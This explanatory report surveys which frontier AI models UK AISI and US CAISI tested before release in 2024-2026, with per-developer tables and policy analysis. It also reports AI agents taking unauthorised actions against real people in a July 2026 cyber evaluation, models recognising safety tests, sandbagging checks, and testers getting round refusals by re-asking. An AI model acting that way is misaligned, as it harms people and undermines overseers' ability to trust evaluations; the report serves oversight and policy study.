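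This is the nearest thing to an official coverage figure, but it leaves out every Chinese developer, as well as Meta and xAI, which made three of the nine American flagship releases in the first half of 2026. If it is accurate, Britain tested the other six American flagships (67%), which is six of the 18 releases from all nine developers (33%). If "recent" went back to January 2025, the American share would be 19 of 26 (73%), so the missing start date affects the result less than the missing companies do. Any American tests of Meta or xAI models would raise these shares, which count only British tests.

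Narayan did not define "core," which is a looser word, so any model the institute skipped could be called non-core. Under the flagship rule, "core" presumably includes each company's top model but may exclude cheaper lines such as Google's Flash models.

He also said "evaluated" without specifying when. He probably meant before release, since the exchange was about pre-release testing and a few minutes later he told Maynard that Britain got "a first look at the models well before deployment". His claim does not cover how much of their work the testers finished. Maynard objected that the institute had been unable to verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5 and had produced only interim results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in a compressed testing window. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate them, pointed to the developers' safety documents, and offered to send the committee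 more detail.

The minister's claim is best treated as good evidence that the institute usually got the leading models from three companies in early 2026. Ministers are expected to correct the record if they mislead a select committee, and this one volunteered the limits of his knowledge. The Lords statement also supports him on one release. But he gave no list or number, and the published total had not risen to match his claim. Showing that the institute never missed a leading model from these companies would require checking each release.

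The claim was also out of date within three months. In late September, after the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute, Kelly said this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. A senior American official told Politico that putting American testers first "has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, Britain's "first look" had come after the Americans', as Maynard had complained in July. The administration later dropped the request, but the report in The Straits Times shows only that companies could share models with Britain again, not that they did so for each later launch.

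### Secrecy and its costs

The case for secrecy is partly commercial and partly about security. Developers may hand over a model months before launch, so confirming a test would tell competitors that a release was coming. Publishing how testers got past a model's safeguards could also help others do the same. Ilott and Leung said some results were held back because they contained sensitive material, and the institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

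A third consideration, which ministers mention less often, is that naming companies that refuse testing, as the 2024 committee wanted, could reduce the amount of testing. Narayan himself called the institute's access "very tenuous". A company that expected public criticism for handing over a model late, or for handing over one and not another, might prefer to hand over none. Naming companies could also shame them into taking part. Britain has not tried it, so there is little evidence either way.

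These arguments justify withholding results and the names of unreleased models, but they are much weaker for models that have already launched. Their existence is no longer secret, and developers often mention the institute's tests in their own system cards. A minister was willing to name two models in June 2026. Once a year, the institute could publish the number of launched models it had tested before release, without describing any findings. The best objection is that with so few leading developers, even an anonymous count could expose a refusal. If three companies had released six flagships and the institute reported five tests, journalists would soon ask which was missing. That would harm an institute that relies on goodwill, but the committee thought the public should have this information.

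Without such a count, Parliament has trouble checking the government's account. Maynard began his questioning believing that the institute was not testing any models, and minutes later heard that it was testing every model that mattered from three companies. Narayan's written answer in April and the Lords statement in June had already shown that it was testing some models, but neither gave him a way to check whether it had tested all the important ones. In December 2025 the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presented publishing test findings as a way to strengthen transparency and build trust. Less than four weeks later, Narayan refused to say which models the institute had received. The committee also struggled to arrange a meeting with the institute. Byrne, the committee's chair, wrote on 7 September 2026 to press for a date, almost two months after first asking,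 and requested a reply by 15 September.

Miller (2026) reported on 9 June, in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, that the US National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop releasing public reports on its evaluations. Miller's article appeared on a small investment site, but the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal story of the same date, headlined "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow". CAISI gave its total of "more than 40" five weeks before these articles appeared.

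Members of both parties took an interest. Budd, a Republican, referred in his letter to CAISI's published research on security flaws. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna complained in August that CAISI no longer published its results on Chinese models, though he could still quote a finding from a joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3 in July (Khanna, 2026). Earlier in July, five Democratic senators had called the administration's standards opaque and asked how it judged a model's risk to national security (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). National security is a stronger reason to withhold a report on a model's cyber abilities than to withhold the number of models tested. But an order to stop publishing reports also removes the named, dated evaluations that outsiders could have counted themselves.

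## Anthropic and OpenAI releases, one by one

UK AISI tested several of Anthropic's strongest models before launch from late 2025 onward, as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. According to press reports, it did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. CAISI's role is harder to trace because fewer public statements mention it. The record below has large gaps for 2024 and 2025, so it can't be used to calculate the share of either company's models that governments tested before release.

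### The joint tests of late 2024

In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Both tests covered biology, cyber-attacks and software development, and the Claude test also covered safeguards.

Neither test adds to the flagship count, because the upgraded Sonnet kept its old name and o1 is dated from its September preview. A test of o1 would count only if it began before that preview. This is awkward, since the institutes tested both models before customers had them, and a looser rule would count both.

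### Test status of each flagship

The table uses the labels "confirmed tested" and "reported untested" as before. "Not checked" means that we did not establish a model's status from system cards or institute reports. It differs from "not stated" and is not evidence that a model went untested.

| Flagship release | UK AISI | CAISI | Areas tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | not checked | not checked | not checked |
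| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | not checked | not checked | not checked |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (24 Nov 2025) | confirmed tested | not checked | sabotage of safety research |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (5 Feb 2026) | not checked | not checked | not checked |
| Claude Mythos Preview (7 Apr 2026) | confirmed tested | not checked | sabotage of safety research; cyber |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9 Jun 2026) | confirmed tested | not checked | not checked |
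| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 Sep 2026) | reported untested | not checked; press reports mention US access without naming CAISI | not checked |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 Nov 2026) | probably tested before launch | not checked | probably alignment |
| GPT-4o, o1-preview (2024) | not checked | not checked | not checked |
| GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 (2025) | not checked | not checked | not checked |
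| GPT-5.4 (5 Mar 2026) | not checked | not checked | not checked |
| GPT-5.5 (23 Apr 2026) | confirmed tested | confirmed tested | UK AISI: cyber, cyber safeguards. CAISI: biology, cyber |
| GPT-5.6 (9 Jul 2026) | not checked | not checked | not checked |
| GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep 2026) | confirmed tested | not checked | not checked |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (17 Nov 2026) | not checked | not checked | not checked |

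Totals by year or by institute would be misleading. Most of the unchecked releases date from 2024 and 2025, so yearly totals would show testing rising in 2026 even if it hadn't.

Governments probably tested some of the unchecked models. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Narayan's July 2026 claim about "all the core frontier models" would also cover Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, if he was right and meant tests before launch. But neither statement mentions a specific release.

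GPT-5.5 has the clearest record. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), dated the day of the launch, has separate entries for CAISI's work on cyber capabilities and biology, and for UK AISI's work on cyber capabilities and cyber safeguards.

The card also has entries for private testers. SecureBio tested the model on biology, Irregular tested it on cyber, and Apollo Research looked for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. The card lists four evaluations of the model's ability to improve AI systems, and none of their headings names an outside tester. So a release can count as covered by two governments even though some of the dangers its developer considered have no government entry.

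The British tests of Anthropic's models with the most public detail are for research sabotage, meaning whether a model working inside an AI company would undermine safety research it had been asked to help with. UK AISI ran an early version on a preview of Opus 4.5. As part of a continuing collaboration with Anthropic, it then ran an expanded version on pre-release snapshots of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. It also tested Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but described neither as a pre-release snapshot, so it remains unclear from these tests whether Opus 4.6 was tested before release.

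Models sometimes recognise these tests. The Opus 4.5 preview mentioned unprompted that it might be being tested in 12.7% of cases when it answered without reasoning first and 17.1% when it reasoned, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. When testers asked directly, both models could tell the sabotage tests from ordinary use. Good behaviour in such a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in ordinary use.

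UK AISI also tested Mythos Preview's cyber abilities. In results published in April 2026, the model was the first to finish the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

The minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute had access to the next models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, before their release. It is less clear whether the US government tested them. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes the initial deployment of Mythos 5 as "in collaboration with the US government", which could include testing but could equally mean help in choosing which organisations received the model.

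### Smaller models and the detail in system cards

British testing also covered models below the flagship Mythos tier, such as an early snapshot of Opus 4.7. In the card for Opus 5, which is also below that tier, Anthropic reported that UK AISI tested the model on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. According to the card, the model's cyber abilities were above those of Opus 4.8 but below those of Mythos 5.

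The September dispute also suggests that British testers usually saw models below the top tier. The White House reportedly asked the companies to withhold Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which would have made little sense if nobody had expected the companies to share them.

We did not check whether governments tested Claude Sonnet 5 or OpenAI's "Instant" models, the quicker versions of GPT for everyday use. A test of Opus 5 does not count as a test of Sonnet 5, which is a separate model.

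The cards compared here are too few to show whether cards became more or less specific between 2024 and 2026. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card separates the two institutes' work by subject, and Anthropic's summary for Opus 5 names UK AISI and the kind of test it ran. The next Anthropic card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, names METR in its summary, and its cyber chapter's headings list four benchmarks but no cyber range test by UK AISI. The November card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on UK AISI's testing. The differences between Anthropic's headings therefore seem to reflect UK AISI's access more than any change in what the company was willing to disclose.

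### The Mythos 5.1 omission

Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had not given UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had given access to comparable American organisations. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper of concern in Whitehall and at the institute. Officials feared that American AI companies were becoming more protectionist and saw the decision as falling into line with the Trump administration. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described a related British fear that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

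Anthropic gave no public reason and did not answer ITPro's request for comment. The Cabinet Office did not deny the report and told the Financial Times that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". A spokesperson told ITPro that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. That statement is the evidence for the model's entry in the table. According to Ticong, neither side disclosed whether British testers would receive Mythos 5.1 later.

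The reports name only Mythos 5.1, but UK AISI probably did not get early access to Fable 5.1 either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models states that they have identical weights, the trained parameters that determine how a model behaves. An advance copy of Fable 5.1 would therefore have given UK AISI the same underlying model, but neither TNW nor Ticong mentions one. Once Fable 5.1 was on general sale, the institute could have tested it like any other customer, though with safeguards that block many requests about biology and cyber-attacks.

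Mythos 5.1, which UK AISI did not test before release, was Anthropic's strongest model in cyber at the time. In one of the company's tests, a model receives details of crashes in the Firefox browser and has to turn them into working attacks. Mythos 5.1 produced a full attack in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5. But it was no better than Mythos 5 at finding flaws. In a separate test on open-source software, it had some success in 78.7% of trials, compared with 80.0% for Mythos 5. An institute that had examined Mythos 5 would therefore have known a good deal about Mythos 5.1, but not how much better it was at exploiting flaws.

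Two outside contractors tested Fable 5.1 before its launch. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking the model's cyber safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that works across many dangerous tasks. In four sessions its testers obtained a working attack, but only with help from a second, less capable model. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use. This work partly overlaps with a government safeguards test, but Anthropic hired the testers, and they would not normally have the classified knowledge that the British government gave as a reason for having its own institute.

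Testing a model only after its release also has a practical drawback, because customers are already using it when testers find problems. Ticong notes that government testers had previously worked with early versions of Anthropic's safeguards, and that the company changed its defences because of what they found.

Outside observers quoted by TNW reacted differently to the omission. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expected more such refusals because Washington increasingly treats its AI lead as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and considered UK AISI to have more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, an American test would not fully replace a British one. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory.

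### Whether CAISI tested Mythos 5.1

CAISI probably tested the model, but no source confirms it. CAISI has had an agreement with Anthropic since 2024, and the US reportedly had a policy of putting its own testers first for every new frontier model. However, accounts of the Financial Times report mention only comparable or similar US organisations and don't name CAISI.

If CAISI did test Mythos 5.1, the release would count as covered. It would also be the first in the table known to have had an American test but no British one.

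### Whether it was a first

TNW's summary of the Financial Times report says that no major model had previously been kept from UK AISI before launch. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) makes the narrower claim that the institute had never before been left out of pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's models.

The broad version is hard to reconcile with the Commons committee's finding in 2024 that the institute had failed to get some developers' models to test before release. That version could be true only if none of those models was "major", or if those developers later changed their minds.

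The narrow version of the claim is plausible. UK AISI had early access to Opus 4.5, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic's Opus 5 card also reports UK AISI's work on that model. But the table cannot confirm the claim, because it leaves open the status of Opus 4.6 and of every Anthropic flagship before Opus 4.5.

### The July 2026 testing incident

Five weeks before the Financial Times report, UK AISI had disclosed the incident in which AI agents acted against real people during a cyber evaluation. After its security team noticed the problem on 28 July, the institute reviewed 122 runs of the exercise and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*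 (2026) reports nine affected runs out of the 43 that used Mythos 5, or about one in five.

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and it accepted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour. UK AISI (2026) concluded that the incident caused no real-world harm. Both models were already on the market when the security team found the problem, so the incident does not show that either was tested before launch.

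Anthropic also accepted some responsibility, citing failures in security controls and the model's behaviour. It paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring. In its Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cyber evaluations. In later simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, against about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that these figures do not predict real-world behaviour.

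No source establishes that the incident led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. The pause in some external cyber evaluations makes that explanation possible, but Anthropic reportedly gave the model to American testers, so it had not stopped outside testing altogether. OpenAI's model was involved in the same incident, to a much smaller extent, and OpenAI still gave UK AISI access to GPT-6 Astra. The political explanation that British officials favoured fits the White House's request later in September, but that request concerned other models and does not prove why Anthropic withheld this one.

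### Whether British access resumed

The UK appears to have regained access to Anthropic's flagship models with Mythos 5.2, which launched on 9 November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review published two days later, follows the order of Anthropic's system card and includes a section from it headed "UK AISI Testing". The section is among the alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

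For results to be in the card by then, the testing almost certainly began before launch. The heading alone does not show how much access the institute had, or whether it could also test cyber and biology. The table therefore lists the release as "probably tested" rather than "confirmed tested".

TNW had suggested that Anthropic's next frontier launch would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception or the start of a policy. Anthropic reportedly withheld the next model, Opus 5.5, as well, which pointed towards a policy. By November, after Washington had dropped its request, an Anthropic system card again included the institute's work. The interruption was short but covered at least two Anthropic launches, one of them a flagship.

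## Google, Microsoft, xAI, Meta and developers outside the agreements

There is much less public evidence of government testing for other developers' models than for Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Google gave UK AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after launching it in March 2025, but probably gave the institute access to Gemini 3 Pro before its launch that November. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. The agreements made testing possible but do not prove that CAISI tested any particular model. Both institutes also test Chinese models, and their published tests of these took place after the models launched.

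### Test status of each flagship

The table uses the same labels as the one for Anthropic and OpenAI, including "not checked" for releases whose status remains open.

| Flagship release | UK AISI | CAISI | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 1.5 Pro (2024), 2.0 Pro (2025) | not checked | not checked | |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 Mar 2025) | reported untested | not stated | UK AISI had access after launch |
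| Google: Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov 2025) | probably tested | not checked | a parliamentary question refers to access before launch |
| Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro, 4 Argon, 4 Carbon (2026) | not checked | not checked | CAISI agreement in place for the last two |
| Meta: Llama 3, Llama 3.1 (2024) | not checked | not checked | |
| Meta: Llama 4 (5 Apr 2025) | not stated | not stated | |
| Meta: Muse Spark, 1.1, 1.2, Muse Wonder (2026) | not checked | not checked | |
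| xAI: Grok 4 (9 Jul 2025) | not stated | not stated | outside testers, not named |
| xAI: Grok-1.5, 2, 3, 4.1, 4.20, 4.3 | not checked | not checked | |
| xAI: Grok 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 (Jul–Sep 2026) | not checked | not checked | CAISI agreement in place |
| DeepSeek: R1, V3.1, V4 | not stated | not stated | CAISI tested all three after launch |
| Alibaba: Qwen3-Max (24 Sep 2025) | not stated | not stated | |
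| Moonshot AI: Kimi K3 (16 Jul 2026) | not stated | not stated | joint test after launch |
| Z.ai: GLM-4.6 (30 Sep 2025) | not stated | not stated | |
| Z.ai: GLM-5.2 (16 Jun 2026) | not stated | not stated | both institutes tested it after launch |
| 21 other Chinese flagships | not checked | not checked | |

Several of the "not stated" entries come from *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison of eight developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute found no mention of outside testing before release for Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 or Qwen3-Max. xAI told the institute that it had commissioned outside tests of Grok 4 but did not name the testers.

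The same comparison covers two Anthropic and OpenAI releases previously marked "not checked". It lists UK AISI as having received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before launch, and both institutes as having tested GPT-5. Changing both releases to "confirmed tested" brings the two companies' confirmed total to seven of 24 flagships.

| Developer | Flagships | Probably tested | Reported untested | Not stated | Not checked | Known government test after launch |
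|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Meta | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| xAI | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Moonshot AI | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Z.ai | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 53 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 42 | 6 |

These totals are too incomplete to give a useful coverage figure. Governments could have tested anywhere from 0% to 96% of the 25 flagship models from Google, Meta and xAI before release, because only Gemini 2.5 Pro is reported as untested.

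There are no "confirmed tested" entries partly because developers differ in what they disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic often name government testers in their system cards. Google mentions outside testers in its safety documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro but doesn't name them, so a government test of a Google model is harder to find.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety document. It had signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul the year before, which included a pledge to explain "how, if at all," outside parties such as governments took part in assessing a model's risks. Two weeks after the launch, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not answered direct questions about whether it had submitted the model to American or British government evaluators.

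Google published an eight-page model card, its version of a system card, 22 days after launch, with only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April it added a 17-page document in which it mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google did not name the testers in further technical reports up to June, or say whether any government had taken part.

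On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google DeepMind of breaking its pledges, in an open letter that PauseAI published. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was meeting its commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI". It also said it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute, but only after the March release.

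The "reported untested" label is based on that answer. TIME had asked about governments in general, and the only government body Google named was UK AISI. Google also had no announced agreement with the American institute at the time. Still, the answer does not strictly rule out an American test before launch.

The two sides disagreed partly about what counts as a release. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, said in April that the model was "experimental" and that a model card would follow when it went into production. Google had already made it available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. The letter's signatories argued that calling a public model experimental did not remove the company's safety obligations.

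Google's definition also affects what it means by testing before deployment. The Future of Life Institute's comparison lists Google's outside tests as pre-deployment, although outside testers had the deepest access to a preview labelled 05-06, for 6 May, six weeks after launch. Those tests came before the finished version but after customers had the model, so they are too late to qualify under this count's launch rule.

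The Seoul commitments did not require companies to let a government test a model before launch, so Google did not breach them merely by sharing the model with UK AISI afterwards. The complaint about disclosure is stronger, because Google took five months to say publicly whether a government had tested the model. Its answer also showed that when a company says it works with UK AISI on testing, it may mean tests done after launch.

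### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

UK AISI probably had access to Gemini 3 Pro, Google's next flagship, before launch. The parliamentary question of January 2026 referred to "Google DeepMind's provision of pre-deployment access" for Gemini 3 as fact, and Narayan, who declined to discuss any model, did not correct it. The table lists the release as "probably tested" because the question is not a statement by Google or the government.

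Google's statements are consistent with that reading but don't confirm it. Isaac and Larter (December 2025) wrote in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that Google DeepMind had worked with the institute since November 2023 "to test our most capable models". Gemini 2.5 Pro falls within that period, so the tests they describe must include some that began after launch. They also named the private firms Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among those that had tested Gemini 3.

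Isaac and Larter announced a new memorandum of understanding with UK AISI that extended the relationship from testing to research, with shared access to Google's models, data and ideas. The research topics include ways to monitor a model's written reasoning and the effects of AI on users' wellbeing. Their description of the agreement does not include a schedule of releases for the institute to test.

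Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the outside tests in some detail but identifies the testers only as "specialist independent groups". On chemical and biological risks, the testers found that the model could save time for technically trained users but gave others little help, and sometimes made them less effective. They rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four levels. They tested a similar, earlier version of the model, and Google concluded from its own capability tests that the final version was not materially different.

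It is unclear whether any government tested Gemini 3.1 Pro before its launch in February 2026. Narayan claimed in July that UK AISI had evaluated the core models from three companies, which would include Gemini 3.1 Pro if he meant tests before launch. Around the time of the release, critics noticed that Google had upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, a slower and more powerful setting, without publishing safety results. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google replied that the upgrade did not trigger its safety framework's requirements, but that it had run extra tests and would share them. This report does not count Deep Think as a separate flagship, so a large capability gain of this kind can be missing from both the count and the developer's usual reporting.

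Gemini 4 Argon was Google's first flagship model after the company's agreement with CAISI. Google limited the first release because of safety concerns, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google published its safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), with the general release on 13 October. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external safety testing and on work with "other third parties", but the headings do not show whether any of the testers was a government.

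Some government bodies may have had early access to Argon through Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, which helps governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. A government using the model this way is a customer and may learn a good deal about the model's cyber abilities, but it is not testing whether the model is safe to release.

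### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. NIST said the new agreements covered evaluations before release, assessment afterwards and "targeted research". Evaluators from across government regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists CAISI convenes from several agencies. The 2024 agreements were still ongoing, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, so CAISI had agreements with five American developers, not including Meta.

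UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that Microsoft, Google and xAI would all hand models to both institutes, but NIST's announcement covered only the American agreements, and the new British partnership was with Microsoft alone. Google already had a testing relationship with UK AISI. The posts listed on UK AISI's website up to late October 2026 include none about a partnership with xAI.

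The Microsoft agreements also differ. In the United States, Microsoft and CAISI are to improve methods for adversarial testing, which looks for unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse a system, and to build shared datasets and procedures. In Britain, Microsoft's work with UK AISI covers high-risk capabilities, the strength of safeguards and how conversational AI affects people in sensitive situations. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that national security testing needed expertise "uniquely held" by the two institutes and the agencies they work with. Much of this work is research into how to test, which could go ahead without UK AISI receiving any particular model before launch.

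Google and xAI have together made five flagship releases since signing: Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Carbon, Grok 4.5, Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7. The table lists all five as "not checked" because no government test of them has been confirmed. The senior American official who described testing before release as policy for "every new frontier model" may have meant these companies too. If so, CAISI tested some or all of the five, but a statement of policy is weaker evidence than a report of a test.

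Microsoft's agreement is even harder to match to a release, because the flagship count does not cover its own models. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models, but a test of one of those belongs in OpenAI's record. According to the Future of Life Institute, Microsoft's red team was among the outside groups that examined GPT-5 before release.

### Meta and European developers

Meta took part in the Bletchley Park summit, but little public evidence has appeared since then that governments tested its models. It was not among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May 2026, and UK AISI's list of posts shows no partnership with it. Narayan's claim in July also omitted Meta. The institutes may still have had early access to Meta's models, since a company can share a model without announcing an agreement.

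Muse Wonder, which Meta launched on 12 October 2026, and the three Muse Spark releases before it all have the status "not checked". Meta could have joined the American arrangements after May. Its position matters more than in 2025 because it made four flagship releases in 2026, up from one.

Similarly, the titles and summaries in UK AISI's list of published work name several Anthropic and OpenAI models and three Chinese ones, but no Gemini, Llama, Muse or Grok model. The institute does not publish every result, so it may well have tested models from those lines. Outsiders can still learn more from its published work about Kimi K3 than about any Google, Meta or xAI model.

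There is even less evidence on European developers. None had signed an agreement with CAISI by May 2026. UK AISI lists a partnership with ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, on the security and social effects of synthetic voices, but none with a European developer of general-purpose frontier models. The flagship count excludes releases by the French developer Mistral, and whether governments tested them has also not been checked.

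### Tests of Chinese models after launch

CAISI has tested Chinese models regularly since 2025. NIST released the first evaluation, of DeepSeek, on 30 September 2025 and said President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. The table shows how soon after launch results came out.

| Model | Launch | Results published | Days after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
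| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 Aug 2025 | 30 Sep 2025 | 40 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 Nov 2025 | 12 Dec 2025 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 Apr 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 Jun 2026 | 17 Jul 2026 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | 23 Jul 2026 | 7 |

The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 8 July, nine days before NIST published it, so the testing was faster than the table suggests. Kimi K2 Thinking is a reasoning version of an earlier model and does not count as a flagship. The DeepSeek evaluation also covered R1, which had been released more than eight months earlier.

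CAISI does not need a developer's permission to test an open-weight model. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud computers and checked its setup by reproducing the company's score on a science test. Neither the developer nor a foreign government can withhold an open-weight model after release, so governments can test as many as they have time for, but only once the models are public.

These evaluations have corrected developers' claims. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, but CAISI (2026) added tests that DeepSeek had not reported and found the model closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. One of the added tests, which CAISI keeps private, involves rewriting programs in another language. V4 Pro scored 44% on it, compared with 60% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5.

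The evaluations also serve a different purpose from pre-launch tests of American models. CAISI's remit covers international competition and possible foreign influence. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, it measured how often answers in four languages repeated Chinese Communist Party positions, and compared the model's downloads with those of its rivals. These findings are useful to officials, but the published evaluations contain no sign that Chinese developers received findings in time to fix a model before release.

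NIST kept publishing some of this work after the White House reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop. It published the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 results in July, and its news list also has an item on GLM-5.3 written after Z.ai released that model's weights. So either Khanna's complaint in August that CAISI no longer published results on Chinese models was too broad, or the restriction did not last.

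Chinese developers' models may undergo other tests before release. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had worked with a Chinese state research academy on safety evaluations.

### Why testing an open-weight model after release is too late

If testers find a way round a closed model's safeguards after launch, the developer can still strengthen its filters, ban the accounts of people misusing the model, limit access or withdraw the model. These measures all depend on the model running on computers the developer controls. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. People can then copy the model, run it privately and remove its safeguards.

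Released weights include the model's refusal training, but users can often undo it with further training. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) described the model's performance on safeguards and security as mixed. In the accompanying summary, CAISI (2026) said that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, but that anyone running such a model themselves could get around its safeguards. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

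If a government tests a model before release, the developer can still delay releasing the weights, keep the model closed, or remove dangerous material from the training data and train again. UK AISI studied this kind of data removal in open-weight protein models and reported in October 2026 that it was effective, though further training might undo it. After release, people can already download the model, and a government that tests it can only warn them about it.

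Some developers launch an open-weight model as an online service shortly before releasing its weights. Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, after the launch, so it does not count as a pre-deployment test under the launch rule. It would count if the rule used the date of the weight release, which is arguably more important for safety because releasing weights cannot be reversed.

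The testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyber-attacks. It completed an average of 17 steps of UK AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 real flaws in browser software, it never gained full control of a target, while the leading models did so for about 20 flaws on average. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers could run only some of their cyber evaluations. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

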